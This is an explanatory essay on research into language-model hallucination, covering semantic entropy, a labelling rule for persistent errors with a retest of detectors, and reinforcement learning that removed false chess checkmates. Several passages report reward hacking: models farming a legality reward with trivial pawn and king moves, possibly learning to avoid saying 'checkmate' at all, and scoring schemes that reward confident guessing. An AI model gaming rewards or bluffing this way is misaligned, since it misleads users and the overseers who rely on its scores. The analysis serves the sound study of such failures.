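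That is an improvement, but most of the unanimous errors still get through. If we set the threshold to accept 95% of the right answers, the system catches 12% to 20% of these errors, whereas semantic entropy misses all of them.

The theory behind the method is also weak. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does not directly make logits high for familiar facts and low for unfamiliar ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of indirect constraints, such as how the network is initialized and how training limits its weights. The method also requires access to the logits, which users of closed models seldom have.

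The errors that are hardest to detect are those a model has learned thoroughly. A myth that appears on thousands of web pages may have high token probabilities and high logits, and the model may repeat it in every sample. A probe trained on labelled answers might still detect the error, but otherwise someone has to check the claim against a reliable source.

### Applying the method to false checkmates

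Semantic entropy could in principle flag some of the false checkmates. A researcher could sample ten explanations of the same position at temperature 1 and group them by whether they contain a claim of checkmate.

| Explanations that announce checkmate | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.33 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.69 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.33 |
| 0 of 10 | 0 |

With only two possible clusters, the score can't exceed 0.69, so a threshold of 0.8, which might suit questions about drugs, would never flag anything here. The score is also the same whether the model announces a false checkmate in nine of its ten answers or in only one, and a position on which it does so all ten times looks as safe as one on which it never does.

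Sorting the explanations by recommended move would be a mistake, because several of Black's 32 legal moves on Board B may be about equally good. If five good moves appeared in two explanations each, the entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61 nats, and the system would raise a false alarm. If the same illegal move appeared in all ten explanations, the entropy would be zero. Disagreement about checkmate, by contrast, always means that some of the explanations are wrong, because a position either is checkmate or is not.

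The program also has to generate each explanation starting from the position itself. If it kept the text that treats the game as over and resampled only the verdict, the samples would probably agree for the reason Chakrabarti describes.

No published study appears to have tested semantic entropy on false checkmates, so it is unknown how many of Kshirsagar's cases it would catch. If the model was repeating a memorised script, as the similar wording on different boards suggests, many of those cases might score zero.

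In chess, though, a program that applies the rules can determine whether a claim is true from a single explanation, without relying on agreement between samples.

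## A second definition of confabulation and a retest of 14 methods

Kim and colleagues define confabulation as an error that persists through every rewording. In their October 2026 paper, they turned this definition into a labelling rule and used it to retest existing methods for handling hallucinations.

Kim and colleagues first checked how other researchers use "hallucination". They read 91 papers about text that had the word in their titles and were published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. About 35% of the papers defined a hallucination as a confident error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as text unfaithful to a source, and 4% as text that contradicts itself. In a small survey of first authors, 23 of 24 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

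The audit also suggests that researchers turn to outside knowledge too early. Among the 31 papers that defined hallucination as a confident or factual error and dealt explicitly with uncertainty, 14 concluded that the model needed new information, most without testing whether rewording the question would fix the error.

### The labelling rule

Kim and colleagues put each question to a model under many conditions that should not affect the answer. They combined 30 paraphrases with three instructions that ask for a short answer and with five decoding settings (greedy decoding, and four kinds of sampling at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.7). That makes 450 combinations. A second scheme adds a fourth instruction, which includes the words "If uncertain, say: I don't know", and has 600. Each question then gets a label for that model:

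1. If the answer to the original prompt is right, there is no error to classify.
2. If that answer is wrong but any other condition produces the right one, the error is a semantic illusion.
3. If no condition produces the right answer but at least one response declines to answer or expresses doubt, the label is expressed uncertainty.
4. If every response is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation in this sense, or a persistent error.

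Because of the order of the steps, one right answer counts for more than hundreds of wrong ones, and one "I don't know" rules out a persistent error. Kim and colleagues count only semantic illusions and persistent errors as hallucinations, because a model that expresses doubt has warned the reader.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two" because they fail to apply their knowledge that the ark was Noah's.

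The rule would be useless if the paraphrases gave away the answer. AI tools wrote them, and the researchers checked them for hints and then compared how probable the model found the right answer A after a paraphrase V and after the original question Q:

ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q)

The difference was close to zero for both semantic illusions and persistent errors, so hints in the paraphrases don't explain why the model sometimes got the first group right.

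### Why about ten paraphrases are enough

To find out how many paraphrases they could drop, Kim and colleagues compared the labels from subsets of the 30 paraphrases with the labels from all 30. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa reached about 0.8 with ten paraphrases, and adding more changed few labels. The decoding setting mattered less. Across settings, Llama's answers had the same wording only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

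Ten paraphrases are usually enough because a model answers several paraphrases of a typical semantic illusion correctly. For the median illusion, about 17% of paraphrases led to a right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama, or roughly 5 and 4 out of 30. Ten drawn at random from the 30 would therefore include at least one that works 89% of the time for Gemma and 82% for Llama. But if only one of the 30 works, a random ten will miss it two times out of three, and the error will look persistent.

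A persistent error becomes a semantic illusion once the model answers correctly under a new condition, and further testing can't reverse that. The measured rate of persistent errors can therefore fall but not rise as researchers test more conditions, so Kim and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model can't access.

Asking for bare answers probably raises the rate. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated what a model has stored from what it can recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model usually produced it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model got it right under four differently worded questions, two of which asked for the relationship in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but the frontier models failed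 to recall 25% to 33% when they answered directly. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. It might also remove some of the errors that Kim and colleagues label persistent.

Models seem to store other facts that they almost never state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list and scored every answer with a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. On 9% of the questions, the right answer scored highest even though it wasn't among the model's 1,000 answers.

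Luck has the opposite effect. Suppose a model knows nothing about a date and guesses evenly among 20 plausible years. In 30 independent guesses, it has a 79% chance of getting the right year at least once, and under the rule the error then counts as a semantic illusion. The rate of persistent errors is an upper bound on questions that the model never gets right, but it could understate how many facts the model lacks. Calderon and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring more than half of the graded responses to a question to be right.

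### Where the two definitions part

Farquhar and colleagues ask whether the answer changes meaning when the seed changes, while Kim and colleagues ask whether the right answer ever appears. These are separate questions, so an error can fall into any of four groups. Imagine a lighthouse that opened in 1911 and a model that first answers 1904 and never expresses doubt:

| | Some tested condition gives 1911 | No tested condition gives 1911 |
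|---|---|---|
| **Samples of the same prompt disagree** | The samples include 1904, 1911 and 1926. This is an arbitrary error and a semantic illusion. | The samples include 1904, 1926 and 1938. This is an arbitrary error and a persistent error. |
| **Samples of the same prompt agree** | Every sample gives 1904, but one rewording of the question gets 1911. This is a consistent error and a semantic illusion. | The model gives 1904 every time, however anyone asks. This is a consistent error and a persistent error. |

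The top-right case would count as a confabulation under both papers' definitions, the bottom-left case under neither, and the other two cases under only one. Li and Du's description, which combines missing knowledge with answers that contradict one another, fits the top-right case best.

Resampling can expose errors in the top row and rewording can correct those in the left column, but the bottom-right case defeats both.

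If the model says "I don't know" under even one condition, Kim and colleagues remove the question from the right-hand column. Farquhar and colleagues have no such rule. They still count an answer that changes with the seed as an arbitrary error, even if the model would have admitted doubt under a different instruction.

### The retest

Kim and colleagues used these labels to retest 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They asked the original authors to run the experiments to ensure faithful implementations, which makes careless tuning a less likely explanation for poor results. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had to answer questions from memory. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions.

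The table gives the share of errors with each label, followed by average results for the seven methods that look for signs of uncertainty. "Corrected" means the share of detected errors for which the method produced the right answer. Each cell shows two figures, the first without the "I don't know" instruction and the second with it.

| Label | Share of errors | Missed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
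| Persistent error | 36% → 4% | 34.2% → 50.4% | 3.9% → 2.2% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% → 64% | 35.6% → 35.9% | 29.5% → 30.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% → 32% | 22.9% → 30.8% | 0.0% → 0.4% |

Without the instruction, the detectors missed persistent errors and semantic illusions at almost the same rate. Across all 14 methods, detection of persistent errors was about 6% lower. The claim that confabulations are a blind spot for detectors therefore rests mainly on the second scheme, in which the seven methods missed half of the remaining persistent errors.

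That increase is easy to misread because the instruction changed only the labels. The methods received the original question under both schemes, so their output for any given answer should have been the same.

By rough arithmetic, the first scheme labeled 36 of every 100 errors persistent, and the detectors missed about 12 of them. The second scheme labeled 4 persistent, and the detectors missed about 2. The 32 errors that changed label must account for the other 10 misses, a rate of about 32%, close to the 30.8% in the table for expressed uncertainty. The miss rate for persistent errors rose because the new labels separated out a small group that had been harder to detect all along, not because the detectors had become worse.

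The same point weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that the seven methods fail by scoring expressed uncertainty too high. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave it an average hallucination score of 0.61 under the first scheme and 0.57 under the second, higher than they gave either kind of hallucination. Kim and colleagues call this a failure because a model that admits doubt is not hallucinating. But the label applies to the whole question, even if the model admitted doubt only once, under an instruction other than the original prompt. Most of the questions labelled expressed uncertainty under the second scheme had been persistent errors under the first, so the model had answered the original prompt wrongly and without any sign of doubt, and anyone who received that answer would want a detector to flag it.

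The drop from 36% to 4% is also a poor measure of how well the instruction would work for an ordinary user. It shows that, for most of these questions, at least one response across the tested conditions expressed doubt. A user who adds the sentence to a prompt gets only one response, which may still be a confident false answer.

Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the persistent errors. Methods that supply outside knowledge did best on persistent errors, correcting about 20%, though they also corrected a larger share of semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often doesn't contain the fact the model is missing.

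### Which signals suited which errors

The seven uncertainty-based methods use different signals. Those that use verbal signals, or how sure an answer sounds, were the best at finding expressed uncertainty and the worst at finding persistent errors, since a persistent error contains no hedging. Those that use semantic signals, which come from comparing the meanings of several answers, corrected the most semantic illusions.

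Internal signals come from the model's hidden states or attention patterns. They were the best of the uncertainty signals at detecting persistent errors, which they detected more often than semantic illusions. They also corrected a larger number of persistent errors than the other two kinds of signal.

Gekhman and colleagues offer a plausible reason. They show that a model's hidden states can favour a right answer that the model never outputs. Their internal classifier ranked answers better than the best score based on the model's visible probabilities, by a relative 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. A detector that uses internal signals may therefore be much more useful on one model than on another.

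These comparisons rest on only seven methods. Two are verbal, three are semantic and four are internal, with two methods counted in more than one group. One method is both verbal and internal, so the contrast between those groups depends on the one other verbal method.

Even that method relies partly on the model's hidden states. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, had a judge model rate how doubtful answers sounded, and found that a single direction in the answering model's hidden states controls how much doubt it expresses. Pushing the hidden states along that direction makes the answers more hedged. In their own tests, this reduced confident errors from 32.4% to 22.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses on average, while right answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Under Kim and colleagues' standard for correction, turning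 a confident error into a hedged one gets no credit, because the answer still isn't right.

### Does the result follow from the definition?

Kim and colleagues argue that correction methods don't fail on persistent errors simply because of how those errors are defined, as ones that no rewording or decoding setting corrects. They used the paraphrases only for labelling, and gave the methods the original prompt without the other conditions or the labels. The gap also appeared for methods that don't use paraphrasing, including some that intervene in the model's internal states.

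The reply addresses leakage from the labels to the methods, but the selection effect remains. By definition, semantic illusions are questions the model sometimes answers correctly, and persistent errors are questions it got wrong in every trial. Almost any new attempt by the same model is therefore more likely to succeed on the semantic illusions. Since the model already answers the median semantic illusion correctly on 13% to 17% of paraphrases, some of the 30% correction rate may come from trying again. The near-zero rate for persistent errors is roughly what we should expect from a method that adds no information.

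Other results do not follow from the definition. Outside knowledge worked less well on persistent errors, though it would be natural to expect the reverse. The detection results were not guaranteed either, because a detector might recognise a wrong answer even if the model can never produce the right one. Without the "I don't know" instruction, the seven methods detected both kinds of error about equally well.

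### Small models and widely varying methods

Miss rates varied widely between methods. For persistent errors under the second scheme, the mean miss rate was 50.4%, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. A method one standard deviation better than average would miss about 17% of these errors, and a method one standard deviation worse would miss about 84%. For semantic illusions, the mean was 35.9% and the standard deviation was 24.9 points, so the two distributions overlap heavily. Miss rates don't account for false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

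The correction gap is better supported because it appeared in both models and under both labelling schemes, and the standard deviations were only 8.6 points for semantic illusions and 5.0 for persistent errors.

Both models are small by current standards, which probably affects the mix of errors more than the rule. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models improve mainly by storing more facts, while recall remains a problem. If that holds for other kinds of questions, a frontier model should make fewer errors from missing knowledge, and a larger share of its errors could be corrected by rewording the question or by some reasoning. But their facts came from Wikipedia, which companies probably favour in training, and frontier models may well lack facts from less prominent sources.

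### Semantic entropy was not among the 14

The retest does not cover semantic entropy or cite the 2024 *Nature* paper on it, although Yarin Gal worked on both. The most similar of the 14 methods is *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which samples several responses and flags statements on which they disagree. Kim and colleagues report averages for groups of methods, so readers can't use SelfCheckGPT's result to estimate semantic entropy's.

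The retest may have included semantic entropy as a component of another method, because the detector by Ji and colleagues combines it with verbal uncertainty. In their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.71 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Adding verbal uncertainty raised these to 0.80 and 0.76.

Semantic entropy's score on persistent errors would depend on how many of them are also consistent. Kim and colleagues don't report that number, so their results don't show how well semantic entropy detects the errors they call confabulations.

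## How reinforcement learning reduced the false checkmates

Kshirsagar scored the model's answers with a program that applies the rules of chess, and trained the model to produce higher-scoring ones. Before this training, the version that wrote out all its reasoning announced 28 false checkmates on the 100 test positions, and the version that wrote out only part of it announced 19. Afterwards, neither version announced any on those positions.

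### Learning from a group of answers

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples, an automatic check gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. No person or second language model judges the answers, so the model can't raise its reward by flattering a judge, though it can still exploit a badly designed check.

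Kshirsagar used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from the DeepSeekMath project that compares several answers to the same prompt. It works in four steps:

1. The model samples a group of answers to one position. Kshirsagar's groups had four.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
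4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage become less probable.

For answer *i* in a group with rewards r₁ to r₄,

advantage of *i* = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The algorithm keeps the model from changing too fast in two ways. It limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in one update, and it adds a penalty when the model's probabilities drift from those of a frozen reference copy.

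### The reward for a chess answer

Kshirsagar scored each answer as follows:

- **−1** for an illegal move, an unreadable output or a false checkmate.
- **+1** for correctly announcing a checkmate.
- **exp(−loss/120)** for any other legal move, where the loss is how much worse the move is than Stockfish's preferred one.

The loss is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move as good as Stockfish's scores 1, a move that loses 50 centipawns scores 0.66, one that loses 200 scores 0.19, and one that loses 500 scores 0.02. This is a gated reward, because the program measures quality only after an answer passes the validity test.

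Suppose the model gives four answers to one position. The first falsely announces checkmate, the second makes an illegal move, and the other two make legal moves that lose 50 and 200 centipawns. The mean reward is −0.29 and the standard deviation is 0.73.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False checkmate | −1 | −0.71 | −0.97 |
| Illegal move | −1 | −0.71 | −0.97 |
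| Legal move, loses 50 centipawns | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| Legal move, loses 200 centipawns | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Training on this group makes the false checkmate and the illegal move less likely by the same amount. It also encourages the move that loses 200 centipawns, because that move scored higher than the two failures. If the other three answers had all been legal moves losing 50 centipawns or less, that move would have had a negative advantage.

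If all four answers contain a false checkmate, every reward is −1 and equals the mean. The standard deviation is zero, so programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, and all four advantages are zero. The model therefore learns nothing from the group about which answer to prefer. The same is true of four different illegal moves, or a mixture of illegal moves and false checkmates.

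This helps answer the earlier question of whether the false checkmates were arbitrary errors, whose meaning changes when the model is sampled again. GRPO can make a false checkmate less likely only if the model also gives a valid answer to the same position. Since the false checkmates nearly disappeared, the model must have given both kinds of answer to at least some training positions. We can't tell how many, because the improvement could have generalized from those positions to others where all four samples claimed checkmate. This is likely because the claims were worded almost identically.

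### Why the first reward failed

An earlier version of the reward added points for legality to points for quality. Kshirsagar reports that the model exploited the legality points and that its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning.

If a model earned one point for a legal move and up to half a point for a good one, it could collect most of the reward by pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, which is usually legal and takes no understanding of the position. Finding strong moves is much harder and would add little. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people start optimising for it.

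Kshirsagar argues that the gate fixes this by making legality a condition of entry instead of a prize. But for ordinary moves we can write the gated reward as

reward = −1 + L × (1 + q)

where L is 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise, and q is the quality score from 0 to 1. A legal move therefore still earns at least one point more than an illegal one, however bad it is, and quality adds at most one more. That is also a sum. The improvement must have come from the relative weights, or from how the first version scored quality, and Kshirsagar doesn't give the first version's formula.

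A similar reward led to the same kind of exploitation when Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chess. Their scoring ranked legal moves from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and treated any other answer as an error, which is close to a gate. When they trained the model only on choosing a move, the share of legal moves rose from 34% to 82%, but the average rank of those moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52, about what random legal moves would score. The share of trivial moves, such as pushing edge pawns and shuffling the king or rook, rose from 4% to 55%.

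Better preparation helped more than changing the form of the reward. Dionisopoulos and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a large set of strong moves and other chess data, then trained it on four chess tasks at once. With this training, trivial moves rose only from 3% to 12%, while the average rank rose from 0.62 to 0.82.

### Results on the 100 test positions

Kshirsagar trained the written-reasoning version for 500 steps and the silent-reasoning version for 150. An answer counts as agreeing with the engine if it gives Stockfish's first choice.

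| Model | Legal moves | False checkmates | Agreement with engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before | 38 | 28 | 9 |
| Written reasoning, after | 52 | 0 | 10 |
| Silent reasoning, before | 48 | 19 | 10 |
| Silent reasoning, after | 61 | 0 | 9 |

In the silent-reasoning run, false checkmates had fallen to 2 by step 100 and reached 0 by step 125. The record of the first 100 steps was lost in a crash, so we don't know whether the fall was gradual or sudden.

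Chance can't plausibly explain drops from 28 to 0 and from 19 to 0 on the same boards. The gains in legal moves are less certain. If we treat the results as independent samples, the rises of 14 and 13 points are each about two standard errors. When Kshirsagar ran the trained silent-reasoning model again, it made 58 legal moves instead of 61. The 9-point gap between the two trained versions could be chance, so there is little evidence that silent reasoning helped the model play more legal moves.

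Each result comes from one training run, so another run with a different random seed might give different numbers. The preprint has a single author and has not been peer reviewed. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and share the reward and the test boards, so the two zeros are less independent than Kshirsagar claims. The successful runs also followed failed attempts, including the summed reward and a learning rate that damaged the silent-reasoning model, and Kshirsagar used the same 100 positions to monitor the later training. These choices could make the legality figures look somewhat better than they should, but they could hardly have produced the fall in false checkmates.

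### A run that stopped at 15

A third run used the same kind of reward but did not get rid of the false checkmates. In the main silent-reasoning run, the reward could change only how the model wrote its words, because the silent steps involved no choice between alternatives. For the third run, Kshirsagar had the model pick a token at random from its 20 most likely candidates at each silent step, so the training could also change the silent reasoning.

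This change raised the number of false checkmates from 19 to 26 before any reinforcement learning. The number then fell to 18 at step 50 and 15 at step 100, and was still 15 at step 150. Legal moves rose from 44 to 50.

The gated reward therefore does not guarantee that the claims disappear. Kshirsagar points out that the training method for the random steps uses a biased approximation, so this version may have been harder to train. The remaining claims may also have come from kinds of position where the model announced mate in all four samples, which would have left GRPO nothing to compare. Nobody has tested this, and a longer run might have reduced the number further.

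### Did the model learn to play more legal moves?

A false checkmate is an invalid answer, so a model that stops announcing checkmate has more chances to play a legal move. If every false checkmate counted against legality, the remaining invalid outputs are those that contained an illegal move and no claim of mate. Their number appears to have risen:

| Model | Legal moves | False checkmates | Other invalid outputs | Legal share of outputs without a false claim |
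|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before | 38 | 28 | 34 | 53% |
| Written reasoning, after | 52 | 0 | 48 | 52% |
| Silent reasoning, before | 48 | 19 | 33 | 59% |
| Silent reasoning, after | 61 | 0 | 39 | 61% |
| Random silent steps, before | 44 | 26 | 30 | 59% |
| Random silent steps, after | 50 | 15 | 35 | 59% |

The last two columns are inferred from the published totals. In the written-reasoning version, false checkmates fell by 28, while legal moves and other invalid outputs each rose by 14. In the silent-reasoning version, false checkmates fell by 19, while legal moves rose by 13 and other invalid outputs by 6.

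When the model offered a move instead of announcing checkmate, the move was legal about as often before training as after. The overall gain in legality is about what we would expect if the model had stopped announcing checkmate and otherwise played as before. It may still have got better at finding legal moves, because it now also offers moves on the boards where it used to announce mate, and those could be harder than the rest. On Board A, for instance, Black has only one legal move.

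The calculation depends on how the scoring handled a false checkmate. Kshirsagar reports that every output contained a readable move, so some false claims may have come with a legal move and been counted as both false checkmates and legal moves. Each such case would add one to the number of other invalid outputs before training, and 14 of them would eliminate the apparent rise from 34 to 48. For the silent-reasoning version before training, Kshirsagar says that an audit confirmed the legal moves were genuine and did not come from false checkmates, so the rise from 33 to 39 is more reliable. But a rise of 6 in 100 is small enough to be chance.

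### How close to zero the rate is

In the paper's larger test, the silent-reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning announced 5 false checkmates on 1,000 positions, a rate of 0.5%. Kshirsagar writes that the training "eliminated" false checkmates, but acknowledges that the zero in the smaller test reflects a very low rate, not necessarily exactly zero.

The two results are compatible. If a model makes a false claim on 0.5% of positions, the chance of seeing none in 100 is

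0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

If the true rate of false checkmates is 1%, the chance of finding none in 100 samples is 37%, and if it is 3%, the chance is 5%. A result of 0 in 100 can therefore rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but it can't distinguish 0.5% from zero. A result of 5 in 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 1.2%. A rate of 0.5% is still about 97% lower than the 19% before training.

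The larger test may slightly understate the rate of false checkmates on new positions. It includes the original 100 positions, and the other 900 seem to come from the pool of 4,400 that Kshirsagar set aside for reinforcement learning, so the model may have trained on some of them. Kshirsagar did not repeat the larger test for the written-reasoning version, so that version's result of zero false checkmates is based on only 100 boards.

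Greedy decoding may also hide some of the remaining claims. If training lowered the probability of a claim on some board from 60% to 20%, the claim would disappear under greedy decoding but still appear in one out of five samples at temperature 1.

### The model may have learned never to say "checkmate"

As Kshirsagar acknowledges, the test positions included no real checkmates, so a model that never announces checkmate would score perfectly on this measure.

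The training positions probably contained no real checkmates either. Kshirsagar drew both the test positions and the reinforcement learning positions from a pool of 4,500, which included only positions with a precomputed evaluation of the best move. A checkmated player has no legal moves and therefore no best move. If this filter worked as described, the model could never earn the +1 for a correct announcement and lost a point for every announcement it made, so the simplest way to avoid the penalty was to stop saying "checkmate".

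If the pool had included real checkmates, the same reward would have taught the model to announce checkmate in some positions where it was unsure. Suppose the model assigns probability *p* to a position being checkmate, and its moves earn 0.3 on average when the position is not. Announcing checkmate earns 2*p* − 1 on average, and giving a move earns 0.3 − 1.3*p*, because every move is illegal in a real checkmate. Announcing is better whenever *p* is above about 0.39. A model that was half sure should therefore announce checkmate, and it would be wrong half the time. The reward removes nearly all false checkmates only if the model can read the board well or its training includes no real checkmates.

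Dionisopoulos and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that general chess training does not preserve this kind of skill. They gave their models 600 unusual positions and asked for a checkmating move. Reinforcement learning rewarded other chess tasks, and success on this one fell in 8 of 12 training runs, once from 4.2% to 0.7%. Their best model improved from 10.7% to 14.8%. Finding a checkmating move is harder than recognising a finished game, so these results don't settle what happened to Kshirsagar's model.

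A researcher could easily test this directly by giving the trained model 100 real checkmates and 100 positions like Board A, where a single move saves the king. A model that had learned to tell them apart would announce checkmate in most of the first group and few of the second, while one that had stopped saying "checkmate" altogether would miss all the real ones.

### The rest of the explanation

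The checking program tested only the move and any claim of checkmate. The model could write that a rook attacks the king when it doesn't, and still earn the full reward for a good move. Since GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an answer, it would then make the false sentence more likely along with the move. Kshirsagar does not report how many other false statements the trained model made.

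The reward lists false checkmates among the failures that score −1, though the penalty is no larger than the one for an illegal move. Kshirsagar's description of the disappearance of false checkmates as a side effect, with no signal aimed at hallucination, is therefore only partly true.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues found a clearer side effect. Their reward checked only final answers, but the reasoning also became more accurate. In their best model, the share of moves in the reasoning that were legal rose from 47% to 90%. They used another language model to extract these moves. It could wrongly count a planned later move as illegal, but they found this was rare.

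Accurate reasoning can still have little to do with the answer. One of their models considered moving its king to f2 or using its rooks, but then played a pawn from b2 to b3. Another language model rated how well this model's reasoning matched its moves, and the rating fell during reinforcement learning even as the moves improved. Models trained on sequences of several moves mostly played moves that matched their reasoning.

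A reward can also fail to keep the text readable. Hwang and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model only for finding the best move, apart from small bonuses for format and for writing in English. One of its explanations contains the phrase "a passive and blunt weapon over poor square support" and ends without giving a move.

### What changed inside the model

Kshirsagar again replaced the model's internal vectors, this time after reinforcement learning. The model announced no false checkmates on the 100 boards, whatever filled the four positions. It made 58 legal moves with its own vectors, 58 with a fixed average and 60 with random noise. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on what the silent reasoning contains.

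The model's choices also became steadier. Adding noise changed its move on 18 boards before the training and on only 9 afterwards. This does not by itself show that the model became more accurate, since a steady model can repeat an illegal move as reliably as a legal one.

Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights narrowly. About 86% of the change, measured by the sum of squares, was in the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, and 14% was in the attention parts, which carry information between tokens. Within each weight matrix, the change lay mostly along two or three of 32 possible directions. This would fit a model that had learned something simple, such as avoiding one script, but Kshirsagar hasn't tested what these directions do. He proposes copying the largest ones into the untrained version to see whether legal play improves.

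### Why the moves did not get better

Agreement with Stockfish's first choice stayed at 9% or 10% throughout, and centipawn loss, a finer measure, did not improve either. On the 42 boards where the silent-reasoning model gave a legal move both before and after the training, the median difference in centipawn loss was zero. The average loss was slightly lower before training, by 19 centipawns.

Hwang and colleagues had found a similar plateau in 2025. They used GRPO to train three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on chess puzzles, and accuracy levelled off at 25% to 30%, compared with 60% to 80% for human experts. Fine-tuning two of the models beforehand on about 1,000 examples of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 made their explanations more thorough, but it did not raise the plateau and made one model worse.

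Hwang and colleagues also compared two rewards. One gave a point only for the best move, and the other scored each move by a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it. The graded reward usually worked better, and the all-or-nothing reward failed completely on two of the three models. The way GRPO compares answers within a group may explain this. If a model finds the best move 5% of the time, all eight answers in a group will miss it about two times out of three, and the model then learns nothing from that group about which move to prefer. With a graded reward, eight wrong moves can still get different scores.

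The same arithmetic may explain why their models learned nothing useful without a list of legal moves in the prompt, while Kshirsagar's model improved without one. Kshirsagar had already trained the model by imitation to produce some legal moves, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures.

Hwang and colleagues suspect that the models knew too little chess before reinforcement learning began, and that rewards alone can't supply that knowledge. Kshirsagar treats the flat accuracy as evidence of the same limit rather than of poor tuning. But Dionisopoulos and colleagues exceeded that limit with a model similar in size to Hwang's. After fine-tuning on 120 million tokens, mostly of chess data, and reinforcement learning on about 16,000 problems, the average rank of its legal moves rose from 0.58 to 0.83, and 98% of its moves were legal.

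This result supports the missing-knowledge explanation and counts against a fixed ceiling. Kshirsagar's 12,002 examples were largely prose, whereas the most useful data in the other project were bare moves and move sequences. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* also combined fine-tuning on knowledge from chess engines with reinforcement learning. According to *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), the resulting 4-billion-parameter model found the right first move in 48.1% of puzzles. That isn't directly comparable with Hwang's figure, which counts only complete solutions.

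The model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* improved much more, from an Elo rating of 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of training. It gets its knowledge of the board from a separate chess network connected to the language model. In each round, it analyses the positions after its best candidate moves, combines the analyses into an explanation of the current position, and learns from that explanation.

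## Reinforcement learning on factual questions

In every position in Kshirsagar's test, the player to move had at least one legal move, which the model could in principle work out from the prompt. A model that stopped announcing false checkmates therefore always had a valid answer available. On a factual question, such as what sotorasib targets, a trainer with an answer key can check the model's answer, but a model that never learned the fact can't deduce it from the question. Its only dependable way to avoid a wrong answer is to say "I don't know", so how the reward treats that response matters a lot.

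### When a guess pays

Let *p* be the chance that the model's best answer is right. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing gets an average reward of *p* and abstaining gets 0. Guessing is therefore better on average than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right, even if the model can only guess a birthday by picking a day of the year at random.

Now suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs *k* and an abstention earns 0. Answering then earns on average

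p − k(1 − p) = p(1 + k) − k

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1 the threshold is 1/2, and with k = 3 it is 3/4.

| Chance of being right | Average reward for answering: 1 or 0 | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Penalizing wrong answers does not change a model's incentive to guess if abstentions receive the same penalty. A reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else creates the same incentive as rewards of 1 and 0. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which makes the two schemes identical.

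The thresholds are useful only if the model can estimate *p* at least roughly. A model that has complete confidence in a wrong answer will give it however large the penalty is.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, use this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to explain why false answers survive training.

They first prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, produces errors even if every document is accurate. Roughly, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate at the simpler task of telling valid statements from random false ones. Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the hardest. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof applies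 to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the data, and later training often disturbs that match.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time, which is an arbitrary error in the Oxford sense.

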